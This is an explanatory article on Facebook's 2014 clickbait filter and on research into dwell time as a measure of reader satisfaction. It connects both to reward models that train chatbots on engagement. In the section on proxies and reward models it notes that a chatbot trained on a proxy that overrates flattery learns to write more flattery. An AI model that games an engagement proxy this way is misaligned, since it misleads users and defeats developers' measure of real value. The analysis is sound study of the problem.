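# Time spent after a click as a measure of quality: Facebook's 2014 clickbait filter and the training of AI on engagement

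## What did Facebook change in 2014, and why?

Clickbait is a link whose headline draws clicks by withholding or exaggerating what the page contains. In August 2014 Facebook began to rank such links lower in its News Feed, the list of posts that users see when they open the service. To identify them, it used how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking and whether they liked, discussed or shared the post, rather than the wording of the headline. Facebook assumed that people who stayed away longer were more likely to have found something worthwhile.

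Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that selects items to show each user, have since treated the filter as an early fix for a system with the wrong goal. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) calls clickbait "one of the earliest recognized examples of recommender misalignment" and lists Facebook's use of reading time among the remedies. Chatbot developers now train on similar signals, such as whether a user keeps a conversation going, so the reasoning behind the filter matters beyond news feeds. That reasoning relies on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, reading time, reactions and return visits. Whether engagement can safely stand in for the benefit people get is still an open question.

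### How ranking by clicks rewards clickbait

Facebook explained to reporters how the feed worked in August 2013, a year before the change. A typical user had about 1,500 posts waiting each day, according to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*, and Facebook showed about 300 of them. Its software scored each post by estimating the user's interest from their reactions to earlier posts. Shares counted for more than likes, and likes for more than clicks, according to The Next Web's *Facebook details ‘Story Bumping’ and other News Feed algorithms* (2013).

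Facebook (2021) later published the arithmetic. The 2014 version probably had a similar shape, though outsiders cannot check. For each user and each post, the software predicts how likely the user is to take each kind of action (Y₁ for a like, Y₂ for a comment, and so on). It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Facebook puts the posts with the highest V at the top, then makes some adjustments for variety. Meta's more recent *Facebook Feed AI system* also describes ordering posts by a prediction of what each person will find valuable.

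Two invented posts link to articles about the same city's buses. One is headlined "This City Tried One Odd Thing With Its Buses. Nobody Expected the Result." The other is headlined "Free buses raised ridership by a third, but more of them ran late." Suppose 10,000 people see each post and behave as follows.

| Per 10,000 viewers | Withholding headline | Informative headline |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 150 | 120 |
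| Returns to Facebook within ten seconds | 90 | 24 |
| Median time on the page | 7 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Likes, comments and shares | 6 | 12 |

If a click counts for one point and a like, comment or share counts for three, the withholding post scores 150 + 18 = 168 and the informative post scores 120 + 36 = 156. The withholding post ranks higher as long as each of those responses counts for less than five clicks. The higher rank brings it more viewers and more clicks, which gives the publisher a reason to write the next headline the same way.

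People decide to click before they have seen the page, so a click can reflect only what the headline led them to expect. Ranking by clicks also misses the benefit of an informative headline to people who don't click. In the invented example, 9,880 out of 10,000 people learn how the bus experiment turned out from the second headline without clicking.

*The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026) shows both effects in an experiment with real writers. Serra-Garcia hired 149 freelancers to summarise scientific studies for the public. Some could earn an extra $5 if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, and others if a reader chose to click for more. The writers paid for clicks made no more factual errors, but they put less accurate information into their summaries, especially about methods. Click rates rose from 20% to 25%, while readers who saw only these summaries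 did 6 to 7 percentage points worse on the questions. Readers who clicked went on to learn more, so the extra clicks had some value and the loss of knowledge across all readers was small. UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform* reports that a language model also left out detail when Serra-Garcia prompted it to attract attention.

Withholding information from a headline attracts clicks only up to a point. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) pooled 8,977 headline experiments from Upworthy, a publisher well known for this style, and scored each headline by how concrete its words were. In about half of the experiments, the headlines were already fairly concrete, and the more concrete ones got fewer clicks. In about 9%, the headlines were so vague that the more concrete ones got more clicks. The differences were modest. At the most concrete end of the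 range, the fitted model predicts a click rate of 1.17% for the vaguer headline and 1.06% for the more concrete one. But even a small difference can be enough to rank one post above another.

### The announcement of 25 August 2014

Facebook announced the change in a short post, *News Feed FYI*, by research scientist Khalid El-Arini and product specialist Joyce Tang. They defined "click-baiting" as publishers' posting of links with headlines that urge people to click but give them little idea of what the page contains. They acknowledged that Facebook showed such links to more people and placed them higher because they attracted a lot of clicks. Over time, they wrote, these stories could crowd out posts from the friends and Pages that people cared about. In an initial survey they cited, people preferred, 80% of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article before clicking.

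El-Arini and Tang then described two signals. The first is whether people who click a link tend to spend time away from Facebook or come straight back. The time between a click and the user's return, or next recorded action, is called dwell time, and a click followed by an almost immediate return is called a quick return. The second signal compares the number of people who click with the number who like, comment on or share the post. They took many clicks and few reactions to suggest that people did not find anything valuable behind the link. Chartbeat, a firm that measures reading time for publishers, notes in its post *On the Facebook News Feed Algorithm Changes* that Facebook already used a version of the first signal, time away after a click on an advertisement, when it set advertising prices.

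Suppose Facebook gives no credit for a click if the reader returns within ten seconds, and halves the credit for clicks on any post with fewer than five reactions per hundred clicks. In the bus example, the withholding post has four reactions per hundred clicks and the informative post has ten. The rules, like the posts, are invented.

| Scoring rule | Withholding headline | Informative headline |
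|---|---|---|
| Clicks and reactions only | 168 | 156 |
| No credit for quick returns | 78 | 132 |
| Half credit for clicks with few reactions | 93 | 156 |
| Both rules together | 48 | 132 |

Either rule alone reverses the order and puts the informative post ahead. A much weaker rule, which removes a fifth of the credit for each click followed by a quick return, would do the same. If the gap in clicks were wider, a weak rule would not reverse the order, so the filter's effect depends heavily on its settings.

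El-Arini and Tang did not say how soon a return counts as "straight back", how much weight either signal carries, or whether the software allows for the length of an article. Geier (2014), in *Facebook is cracking down on ‘clickbait’ in your news feed*, noted the same day that Facebook had not explained exactly how it would keep clickbait out. The company also did not report what happened when it tried the change. A year earlier, it had reported results for a different update, which moved unseen older posts up the feed. Likes, comments and shares on friends' posts rose by 5%, and the proportion of stories that people read rose from 57% to 70%. For the clickbait filter, it offered only a forecast that a "small set of publishers" might lose distribution over the following months.

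Facebook gave no cutoff, which worried publishers of short articles. Digiday, a trade publication, pointed to Quartz, whose stories ran to about 400 words, and to a 153-word piece in the satirical newspaper The Onion. Facebook did not reply to Digiday's request for comment. A reader might finish a 150-word item in 35 seconds, which is long enough to pass a ten-second cutoff but not a one-minute one. Chartbeat's chief executive, Tony Haile, argued that short pieces were safe. He reasoned that most page views on the web last less than 15 seconds, so a rule about people who come "straight back" must have a low cutoff. That seems plausible, but Haile was inferring the cutoff from two words in Facebook's post.

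El-Arini and Tang also did not say whether the filter only penalised quick returns or also added credit for every further minute, an omission that matters more for what came later. Only the second rule would give publishers a reason to hold readers beyond the cutoff, and for as long as possible. El-Arini and Tang's wording fits the first rule better, since they contrasted spending time away with coming straight back, but it does not exclude the second. O'Donovan (2014), writing for the journalism site Nieman Lab, thought the change might be a move towards making time on site a main measure, and expected that publishers were already working on ways to keep readers' attention.

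The announcement also defined clickbait by what a headline leaves out, but Facebook's signals measured what readers do. A dull article under an honest headline can produce the same quick returns as a trick. A publisher can also withhold everything in the headline and escape the filter if readers stay on the page. O'Donovan made this point about sites that churn out viral headlines. A spokeswoman for Upworthy told Digiday that the company welcomed a focus on engaged time and claimed 300,000 "attention minutes" for each post it published to Facebook. Facebook did later turn to wording, and its *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) describes a system that looks for phrases common in clickbait headlines.

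The survey supports the filter less than it might seem to. El-Arini and Tang did not report how many people took part, what they saw or how Facebook worded the question. The 80% figure is also ambiguous. *Facebook continues to battle click-bait* (Segal, 2014) reported that 80% of respondents preferred informative headlines, but the original wording is "80% of the time", which could mean a share of choices rather than of people. More importantly, the survey was about headlines, so it supports showing fewer that withhold information but doesn't establish whether time away from Facebook is a good way to find them. El-Arini and Tang used a common-sense argument for that step, and the research on how closely reading time follows satisfaction comes from elsewhere.

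Facebook seems to have kept using clicks as a signal of quality while adding a check on them. The same post announced that Facebook would favour links in its standard preview format over links in photo captions, and El-Arini and Tang supported this partly by noting that the preview format had received twice as many clicks. This is defensible, since a preview shows the opening of the article and helps people decide before they click.

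### Proxies, reward models and Goodhart's law

Facebook wanted to rank posts by something like user value, meaning how much a person benefits from an article by their own informed and considered judgment. Nobody can observe that directly for billions of posts, so Facebook used proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for one that is hard to measure. In 2021, its engineers described a like as "one concrete observable signal that an item has value for someone" and said that they used surveys to check which actions people found meaningful. The 2014 change corrected one proxy, the click, with two others.

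Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target. Clicks probably reflect readers' interests fairly well when nobody is writing for clicks. Once clicks decide how many people see an article, publishers write headlines to get them, and clicks become a weaker sign of interest. Serra-Garcia's $5 bonus produced a small version of this effect within a single writing task. In principle, the law also applies to time spent after a click. Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time spent in an app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Facebook's 2014 signal was time spent outside its app, so the warning does not apply exactly, but publishers could still make reading time their target.

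Chatbot training has the same gap between value and measurement. The usual method has two stages, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, set out. Developers first train a reward model, a model that predicts a score for an output. It takes in a user's prompt and a possible response and returns one number, an estimate of how much the user would like that response. They then let the chatbot produce responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In symbols, they look for the chatbot π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

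average of r(x, y) − β × (distance of π from π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and π₀ is the chatbot before this training. The second term is a penalty for drifting too far from π₀, and β sets its strength. A reward model can also influence a chatbot's output without retraining it. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot generates N responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest.

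Developers often get these scores by paying people to compare responses, which is slow and expensive. They can also use the behaviour of ordinary users, which they get for free. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, Facebook's parent company, did this for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta selected some training examples with models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up.

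Wang and colleagues give a compact account of what such behaviour can reveal. They take copying a response as their example and write

Y = Y* × T

where Y* is 1 if the user really liked the response, T is 1 if the user acts on that opinion, and Y is 1 if the developer sees a copy. A copy thus implies a good response. The absence of a copy implies very little, because people copy a useful fact and seldom copy a line of friendly conversation, however much they enjoyed it. Clickbait breaks even the half of this scheme that looks safe. A click comes before the reader has seen the page, so the signal can be positive when the value is nil. The appeal of the quick return is that it seems to supply the missing evidence of dissatisfaction without anyone having to ask. It does so imperfectly, since a reader who finds the answer in five seconds also comes straight back.

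In both settings, developers fit a system to behaviour because they cannot observe value, but the settings differ in who writes the material. Facebook's software chose among pages that other people had written. It could reorder a user's 1,500 posts but could not write new ones. Publishers did adapt, but they had to guess at rules that Facebook kept secret, then wait for traffic figures to check their guesses. A chatbot in training writes the responses that the reward model scores, and each round of adjustment changes what it writes next. Best-of-N selection falls between the two, because it only picks from a list, as a feed does, but the chatbot wrote the list. If a proxy overrates flattery, a feed that uses it can promote only flattering articles that already exist, while a chatbot trained on it will learn to write more flattery.

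## How well does time on a page track satisfaction with it?

El-Arini and Tang did not show that people who stay away from Facebook longer are happier with what they clicked. Search engine researchers had by then studied a very similar question for about a decade. They wanted to know which results had helped people, but people seldom volunteer an opinion. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (Homma, Seki and colleagues, 2020) reports that users of one joke-sharing app voted on about 2 of every 100 items they opened. A search company can record dwell time for most clicks at almost no cost, so researchers tested how well it identifies satisfied clicks, meaning clicks that gave the user what they wanted.

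Researchers have found only a loose link between time on a page and satisfaction with it. Time is a poor guide to whether any single click satisfied the reader, and the best cutoff between a good visit and a bad one depends on the page, the reader, the task and how the time is measured.

### The 30-second rule

Search researchers often cite a Microsoft study, *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005), as evidence of a link between time on a page and satisfaction. Fox and colleagues used a browser plug-in to record what people did as they searched and to ask them how satisfied they were. They then tried to predict the ratings from behaviour such as which results people clicked, how long they stayed and how they ended the session. The behaviour and the ratings were strongly correlated. A strength of the study is that the ratings came from the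 searchers themselves, since an outsider would have to guess what they wanted. Fox and colleagues also noted that asking for ratings takes up people's time and can change how they search, so the prompts may have affected the behaviour they recorded.

Researchers came to count a click as satisfied if the user stays on the page for at least 30 seconds, but they disagree about where this rule came from. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) credits Fox and colleagues, while *A Term-Based Methodology for Query Reformulation Understanding* (2016) credits a 2007 paper by White and Drucker. The 2016 paper also includes a small test of the rule. When people reword a search, they often add words they have just read, so their next query should share more words with a page they read properly. The similarity between page and query rose slightly with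 time on the page, but the results were too variable to support a conclusion and showed no distinct change at 30 seconds.

### What Kelly and Belkin found

Later researchers cite a 2004 paper by Diane Kelly and Nicholas Belkin for opposite findings. Kim and colleagues cite it as demonstrating a correlation between time spent on a document and its relevance. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, cite it as finding that reading time does not indicate relevance.

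*Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004) supports Joachims and colleagues. Kelly and Belkin gave laptops to seven doctoral students and logged their browsing for fourteen weeks. Each week the students sorted pages they had visited by task, such as shopping or dissertation research, and rated each page's usefulness on a seven-point scale. Kelly and Belkin found "no general, direct relationship between display time and usefulness". Only one student spent significantly longer on more useful pages. For five of the seven, time differed significantly by task. One student, for example, spent longer on news than on shopping.

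Kelly and Belkin had found much the same three years earlier. In *Reading Time, Scrolling and Interaction* (2001), they analysed 561 documents that six people opened during assigned search tasks. The searchers spent an average of 27.6 seconds on documents they saved as relevant and 25.6 seconds on the rest. Individual times varied by about 25 seconds either way, so a two-second difference could easily be chance.

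These studies are small, and Kelly and Belkin did not claim that their seven students represented anyone else. The studies could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one, since the 2004 analysis covered about 2,750 page visits.

Time on a page may track satisfaction better for news than for search. The 2001 paper tested earlier work by Morita and Shinoda, who had found that people reading online newsgroups spent longer on the articles they rated as interesting. Kelly and Belkin suggested that searchers might differ because the newsgroup readers had chosen their topics and only had to read and score what arrived, whereas the searchers were working on unfamiliar questions under time pressure. A person scrolling through Facebook seems closer to the newsgroup reader, which gives the filter's approach some support.

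If time on a page depends on the task, a search engine could set a different cutoff for each task. White and Kelly (2006) tested this by comparing four algorithms that used display time to estimate relevance. *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features* reports that fitting the cutoff to the task improved the results.

### How much dwell time adds to a prediction

Kim and colleagues developed the same idea much further at Microsoft. They sampled 7,500 queries from ten days of a commercial search engine's logs, along with the clicks that followed, and measured the time from each click to the user's next click or query. Human judges looked at each query, the queries before and after it, and the page the user had clicked, then rated the user's likely satisfaction on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues counted the top two ratings as satisfied. Two judges rated each click, and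 a third settled disagreements.

The judges rated 82.8% of the clicks as satisfied. A model trained on that mix could do well by calling every click satisfied, so Kim and colleagues discarded satisfied clicks at random until they made up half the set. That left 3,204 clicks, on which guessing would be right half the time.

They give two examples of clicks that the 30-second rule misclassifies. One person searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" and spent 55 seconds on a page that was hard to read, but the judges thought the person left dissatisfied. Another wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm and found a satisfactory answer in 19 seconds.

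To allow for such differences, Kim and colleagues needed to know how long satisfied and dissatisfied visits usually last on each kind of page. The judged clicks were too few for that, so they took another 104,000 from the logs and labelled them by a cruder method. If the user reworded the search afterwards, they counted the click as dissatisfied, and otherwise as satisfied. They used 91,000 of these to sort clicks into groups by the topic of the query or page, the type of query and the reading level. Within each group, they fitted one curve to the satisfied times and another to the dissatisfied times. Both curves had the form of a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times:

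f(t) = tᵏ⁻¹ e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θᵏ)

Here t is the time in seconds, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches or compresses it, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. The researchers dropped groups that the curves fitted badly, which left 213 of 269. For clicks outside any group, they trained another model to predict k and θ from features of the page, including its word count.

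The time after which a visit was more likely to be satisfied than dissatisfied varied with the page's difficulty and topic. It was about 160 seconds on easy pages, about 175 on moderately difficult ones and over 200 on difficult ones. It was about 210 seconds for technical help with computers and much lower for shopping. Dissatisfied visits also lasted longer on harder pages. Their most common length was around 30 seconds on moderately difficult pages and over 50 on difficult ones, so a person who stays for 30 seconds on a difficult page may still be working out that it's no use.

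Kim and colleagues then returned to the 3,204 judged clicks and tested several ways of predicting satisfaction.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dwell time alone | 56.8% |
| Dwell time, plus features from the fitted curves | 70.0% |
| Query and page characteristics, without dwell time | 73.7% |
| Query and page characteristics, plus dwell time | 74.2% |
| Query and page characteristics, plus features from the fitted curves | 80.9% |

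Dwell time alone predicted satisfaction little better than guessing. A model given information about the query and the page, but no timing, did far better, and adding the raw dwell time made no significant difference. Adding features derived from the fitted curves raised accuracy from 73.7% to 80.9%, but some of that gain may not come from timing. Five of the eleven features that Kim and colleagues derived from the curves, such as the average length of a satisfied visit to that kind of page, don't use the dwell time of the click being judged and mainly indicate what kind of page it is.

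### What a long or short visit implies

The 82.8% figure matters as much as the curves. When most clicks are satisfied to begin with, a short visit is weak evidence of a bad page. Suppose that 70% of satisfied clicks and 40% of dissatisfied clicks last at least 30 seconds. These two rates are invented, but they give time a fair amount of diagnostic power. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a long click is satisfied:

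P(satisfied | long) = P(long | satisfied) × P(satisfied) / P(long)

Out of 1,000 clicks, 828 are satisfied, and about 580 of those are long. Of the 172 dissatisfied clicks, about 69 are long. So about 89% of the 649 long clicks are satisfied. Of the 351 short clicks, 248 are also satisfied, or about 71%. A search engine that treated every short click as a failure would be wrong more than twice as often as it was right.

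The measured rates are lower than the invented ones. Using dwell time alone, Kim and colleagues' model recognised 51.8% of satisfied clicks and 61.8% of dissatisfied ones. In the original mix, 83% of clicks were satisfied. If the model performed equally well on that mix, 87% of the clicks it labelled satisfied would actually be satisfied, as would 79% of those it labelled dissatisfied.

The base rate of satisfaction may be different for clicks in a feed than for clicks in search results. A searcher has said what they want and the search engine has ranked pages to match, whereas a Facebook user arrives without a question and reacts to a headline that the publisher may have written to attract clicks. This suggests that a smaller share of feed clicks satisfy the reader, though people with no particular question might be easier to please. El-Arini and Tang gave no figure for Facebook. The table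 keeps the 70% and 40% rates and changes only the base rate.

| Share of all clicks that satisfy | Chance that a long click satisfied | Chance that a short click satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 82.8% | 89% | 71% |
| 50% | 64% | 33% |
| 30% | 43% | 18% |

In the last row, where clickbait is common, most short visits are bad, so penalising them leads to relatively few mistakes. But most long visits are bad too, so penalising quick returns works better there than rewarding long stays.

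Facebook also had an advantage that these sums leave out. It was judging links by what people *tend* to do after clicking, as El-Arini and Tang put it, and averaging over a link's many clicks removes much of the noise. At the same invented rates, 64% of visitors will stay for 30 seconds on a link that satisfies 80% of them, compared with 49% on a link that satisfies 30%. With 1,000 clicks on each link, chance would move either figure by only a point or two, so Facebook could tell the links apart even though it could infer little about any one visitor.

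Averaging over many visits does not remove an error that is in the same direction on every visit. If an article takes 25 seconds to read, most of its satisfied readers will leave before the cutoff, so the measure will underrate the article however many clicks it includes.

### Errors in the measurement

A website usually cannot track what a person does after leaving it. Facebook measured the time people spent away from Facebook, which could include reading the article, following links from it or answering the phone. Search engines have the same problem. In a second paper, *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (2014), Kim and colleagues compared three ways of measuring the time spent after a click, using logs from people who had agreed to share data from a browser toolbar. In their example, a person who searches for "Garfield" spends 145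 seconds away from the search engine but only 40 seconds on the clicked page.

| What the clock measures | Mean for satisfied clicks | Mean for dissatisfied clicks | Accuracy from this time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the next action on the search engine | 265 s | 179 s | 56.8% |
| Time on the clicked page | 72 s | 68 s | 50.9% |
| Time on the clicked page and pages reached through its links | 287 s | 155 s | 60.1% |

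Time on the clicked page was almost useless by itself. Kim and colleagues thought this was because a good result often sends people on to another page, so a successful visit can last less than five seconds. Time away from the search engine did better because it includes that further reading, although it also includes a lot else. This mildly supports Facebook's measure, which was of the same general kind. Combining all three times raised accuracy to 67.2%. The paper is not an independent check on the earlier one. Both report the same number of judged clicks, the same share satisfied and the same 56.8%, so they probably share a set of judgments.

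Time away from a site also can't be measured if the user never comes back, as when a reader finishes an article and puts the phone down. Time on the page may include time the reader spends doing something else while the page is open.

Kelly and Belkin had a more basic problem with measuring the time itself. Their logging software sometimes crashed on the students' laptops, and they had hoped to fill the gaps with times from a server that relayed the students' page requests. For the 2,776 pages with both measurements, the correlation between the two was 0.013, which is effectively zero. They threw out the server times, and with them 42% of their timing data. Any company that uses dwell time has to check that its software correctly records how long people spend on a page.

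The answer also depends on who judges the page. In *Explicit In Situ User Feedback for Web Search Results*, Kim, Teevan and Craswell (2016) collected ratings from searchers themselves. (The first author is a different Kim.) When people pressed the back button to return to the results, the search engine asked them for a thumbs up or thumbs down on the page they had just left. The dividing line between the two was 87 seconds on the page, almost three times the usual 30. The users' ratings also differed significantly from those of trained assessors.

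The 87-second cutoff isn't necessarily more accurate than the 30-second one, because Kim, Teevan and Craswell asked only people who came back, and many people who find what they need have no reason to. Their sample therefore probably had a higher share of disappointed visitors than search traffic as a whole, which alone would raise the cutoff. A high share of dissatisfied clicks also helps to explain the crossing points of 160 seconds and more in the 2014 study, where satisfied and dissatisfied clicks were equally common by design. With 82.8% of clicks satisfied, a visit of a given length would have to be nearly five times as common among dissatisfied clicks as among satisfied ones before it probably indicated dissatisfaction. A cutoff from one setting can't simply be applied to another, so one from web search can't be applied to a news feed.

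### Adjusting for device, topic and length

Yahoo's researchers took up the problem for news and other recommended content in 2014. Yi, Hong and colleagues, in *Beyond Clicks*, found that people spend less time per article on phones and tablets than on desktop computers, and less on a slideshow than on an article. A recommender that compared raw times would favour whatever people happened to read on a desktop. Yi and colleagues converted each time to a common scale:

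z = (ln t − μ) / σ

t′ = exp(μ₀ + σ₀ z)

Here t is the observed time, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the logarithm of time for visits of the same kind, such as slideshows on phones, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities for a reference kind, such as articles. The first line measures how unusual the visit's length was for its kind, and the second converts that back into seconds. Logarithms are useful because most visits are short and a few are very long.

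Suppose the typical article visit lasts 30 seconds on a phone and 50 seconds on a desktop, with the same spread on the log scale. A 45-second phone visit is 1.5 times the typical length, so it counts the same as a 75-second desktop visit. Yi and colleagues reported that recommenders using dwell time performed competitively, both on past data and with live users.

The same formula works for groups defined by topic or length, but the groups need to be chosen carefully because the formula treats a typical visit to one group as equal to a typical visit to another. That is right if people leave slideshows sooner because slideshows are quick to look through. But if they leave sooner because most slideshows are poor, the adjustment hides the poor quality that the recommender ought to detect.

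Xie, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation*, dealt with length differently for Top Stories, an article feed in the Chinese messaging app WeChat. They argued that a recommender trained on raw time will favour long items and heavy users. Video recommenders have the same bias, because a viewer can spend ten minutes on a long video but only seconds on a short one. Zheng and colleagues had proposed scoring each viewing by comparing the time watched with the average for videos of similar length. Xie and colleagues objected that this discards the actual number of seconds, which they saw as time that people give up for what they value.

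Their solution has two parts. They first decide which clicks count as a "valid read". Any visit longer than 15 seconds counts. Visits by people who clicked fewer than seven items in the past week count too, so that the system can learn something about light users. So does a visit that is longer than the shortest 10% of visits to the same item, which protects items that are quick to read. Anything under 5 seconds is excluded. They then weight each valid read by a curve that rises steeply at first and soon levels off:

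weight = 2.319 / (1 + exp(−(t − 15) / 20)) − 0.744

This rule gives a 5-second visit a weight of 0.13, a 15-second visit 0.42, a 30-second visit 0.83 and a one-minute visit 1.35. A two-minute visit gets 1.56 and a ten-minute visit less than 1.58, so a publisher who has held a reader for two minutes gains almost nothing by holding them longer.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on nearly 5 million users in a seven-day A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to versions of a product and compares the results. The click rate rose by 2.6%, and people saw and clicked on more items. Total dwell time fell. The longest visits became shorter and the shortest became longer. Xie and colleagues had intended this change in visit lengths because they wanted people to read efficiently rather than "be stuck in our system".

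These results show that the method changed what people read and that they used the feed more. Xie and colleagues did not report asking people how satisfied they were, so the results don't establish that satisfaction rose. The researchers set the 15-second cutoff at one standard deviation below the average length of all visits, on a log scale, so it marks visits that are short for WeChat rather than visits that disappointed people. The protection for short items could also let clickbait through. If nearly everyone leaves a page within 6 to 12 seconds, most of those visits still count as valid reads because they are normal for that page, though the low weights limit the effect.

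### Are concise articles penalised?

The publishers who worried about short articles in 2014 had a reasonable case, depending on the cutoff. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a 150-word item takes 35 seconds to read in full and a 400-word article takes about 93. The shorter item would narrowly pass a 30-second cutoff but fail one of 87 seconds, which the longer article would narrowly pass. Homma and colleagues mention a study of news by Lu and colleagues that put the threshold for liking an article at 52 seconds, which the shorter item would also fail. Facebook's own cutoff was probably much lower than any of these.

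Even a cutoff of a few seconds affects a lot of visits. Homma and colleagues studied about 3.25 million clicks by 12,000 users of Gunosy, a Japanese news app, in April 2020 and found that 28% of visits lasted 5 seconds or less. Many of these were surely mistakes or disappointments, but some people may have opened an article to see a picture and left after seeing it.

Homma and colleagues grouped the users by the kinds of headline they clicked. The median visit ranged from 8 seconds among people who mostly read about pop idols and models to 27 seconds among readers of politics and coronavirus news. Cooking and lifestyle readers had a median of 13 seconds, although articles in that area tended to be longer than the others. Across the whole app, the correlation between an article's length on the screen and the time people spent on it was only 0.088. A uniform time cutoff on that app would therefore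 penalise some subjects, and the people who like them, more than it would penalise short articles, and correcting for word count would not remove that bias.

They also removed the short visits from each user's history and grouped the users again. About 31% ended up in a different group. This is good evidence that short visits reflect people's tastes, and a recommender that ignored them would misjudge what some users like to open. It is weaker evidence that the visits were satisfying, since people can be consistently drawn to headlines whose pages disappoint them.

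Some searches are clearer cases of people getting what they want very quickly. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) studied searches in which nobody clicked a result. It cites a 2009 estimate that 36% of such searches on American phones were probably successful, because the results page contained the answer. In its own study, 60 people looked up things like unit conversions and sports scores and then rated their satisfaction. Time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction, either in that study or in a larger set of searches rated by paid judges. People scrolled less when they were satisfied, though the correlation was slight.

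An informative headline can shorten visits too. Someone who learns from the headline that free buses raised ridership by a third may open the article to check one detail, find it and return to Facebook within ten seconds.

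## Did the filter reduce clickbait, and what did Facebook add to it?

The 2014 filter probably reduced clickbait, and Facebook said two years later that it had helped, but there is no public measure of how much. The traffic losses that people often attribute to the filter began about nine months before Facebook announced it. Between 2015 and 2017, the company added further measures of reading time, and then software that evaluated headlines and web pages directly.

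### Facebook's verdict in 2016

In August 2016 Facebook wrote that the 2014 update "helped", but that Pages still relied on clickbait headlines and people still asked for clearer ones. Adam Mosseri, the vice president in charge of News Feed's product management, told USA Today that week that Facebook had made improvements, "but clearly that was not good enough" (Guynn, 2016, *Facebook is cracking down on 'clickbait' again*). He also said Facebook received thousands of complaints about clickbait a day, according to Reuters' *Facebook's News Feed to show fewer 'clickbait' headlines* (2016). That number is hard to interpret without an earlier one to compare it with. Facebook had 1.7 billion users, so even 10,000 complaints a day would be one for every 170,000 users.

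Facebook could have measured the filter's effect with an A/B test. If it ran one, it has not published the result, and outside researchers don't seem to have produced a controlled estimate either.

Researchers have had more success with recent changes to the feed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) looks for abrupt shifts in the number of reactions to news outlets' posts and compares their dates with known changes to the feed. In 2023, average reactions fell from 845 to 520 around the time Facebook further reduced political posts and blocked news in Canada. They rose from 633 to 1,193 when Meta largely abandoned its efforts to show less news. This method relies on timing, so it can't easily separate two changes made in the same weeks. It would have that problem with August 2014, because El-Arini and Tang announced the preference for standard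 link previews in the same post as the filter.

### Upworthy's lost traffic

*The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (2019) makes the strongest claim for the filter. According to the paper, Facebook used reading time to measure readers' regret and "(largely) solved" the problem of headlines that withhold information, and Upworthy's business then collapsed. The paper dates the change to November 2013, but El-Arini and Tang wrote in August 2014 that Facebook "will start" to use time away from the site, so most of the collapse happened before the filter could have caused it.

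Upworthy gave its own visitor numbers to NPR, which published them in *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever* (2017).

| Date | Upworthy's monthly visitors |
|---|---|
| Peak, late 2013 | 87 million |
| December 2013 | 68 million |
| January 2014 | 49 million |
| November 2014 | about 20 million |
| June 2017 | about 20 million |

Upworthy lost 67 million monthly visitors between its peak and November 2014. It had lost 38 million of them by January 2014, seven months before the filter, and probably lost some of the other 29 million before the filter too. The audience-measurement firm comScore counted fewer visitors in April 2014 than in any month since August 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Upworthy’s Traffic Is Still Headed Down. Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014). The filter can therefore account for less than half of the fall, and perhaps for very little of it.

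Facebook may well have caused the earlier losses in another way. Digiday reported in *Facebook withdrawal* that comScore's figures fell by 51% for Upworthy, 47% for Elite Daily, 22% for Vice and 16% for the Huffington Post between November 2013 and January 2014. Such different sites are unlikely to have lost readers together by coincidence. Business Insider linked the declines to a December 2013 ranking change that favoured "high quality" content, though it noted that one other big viral publisher had avoided them.

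Upworthy's leaders disagreed about what caused the decline. Co-founder Peter Koechley pointed out that the site still had more visitors in January 2014 than in October 2013. His co-founder, Eli Pariser, blamed Upworthy itself in 2014 but told NPR in 2017 that Facebook's wish to promote its own content had caused much of the decline. Amy O'Leary, who ran the site's editorial side, told Fortune (2015) that she didn't know whether anyone could attribute the decline to one change by Facebook.

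Traffic after August 2014 is better evidence of the filter's effect. Digiday's *Upworthy’s original content push is starting to show results* reported that comScore counted 16.5 million visitors to Upworthy in September 2015, 34% fewer than a year earlier. That drop is consistent with the filter still reducing the site's reach. But Upworthy had also spent much of that year replacing other people's videos with its own reporting, and it had let some writers go, so the drop may partly reflect changes to the site itself.

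Publishers' traffic in 2016 is also hard to interpret, because Facebook began giving priority to posts from friends and family that June. Mosseri said the change had cut some publishers' readership by about 5%, while Ingram (2016), in *You'll Never Guess What Facebook Is Doing to Reduce Clickbait*, put some losses as high as 30%.

### How much clickbait remained

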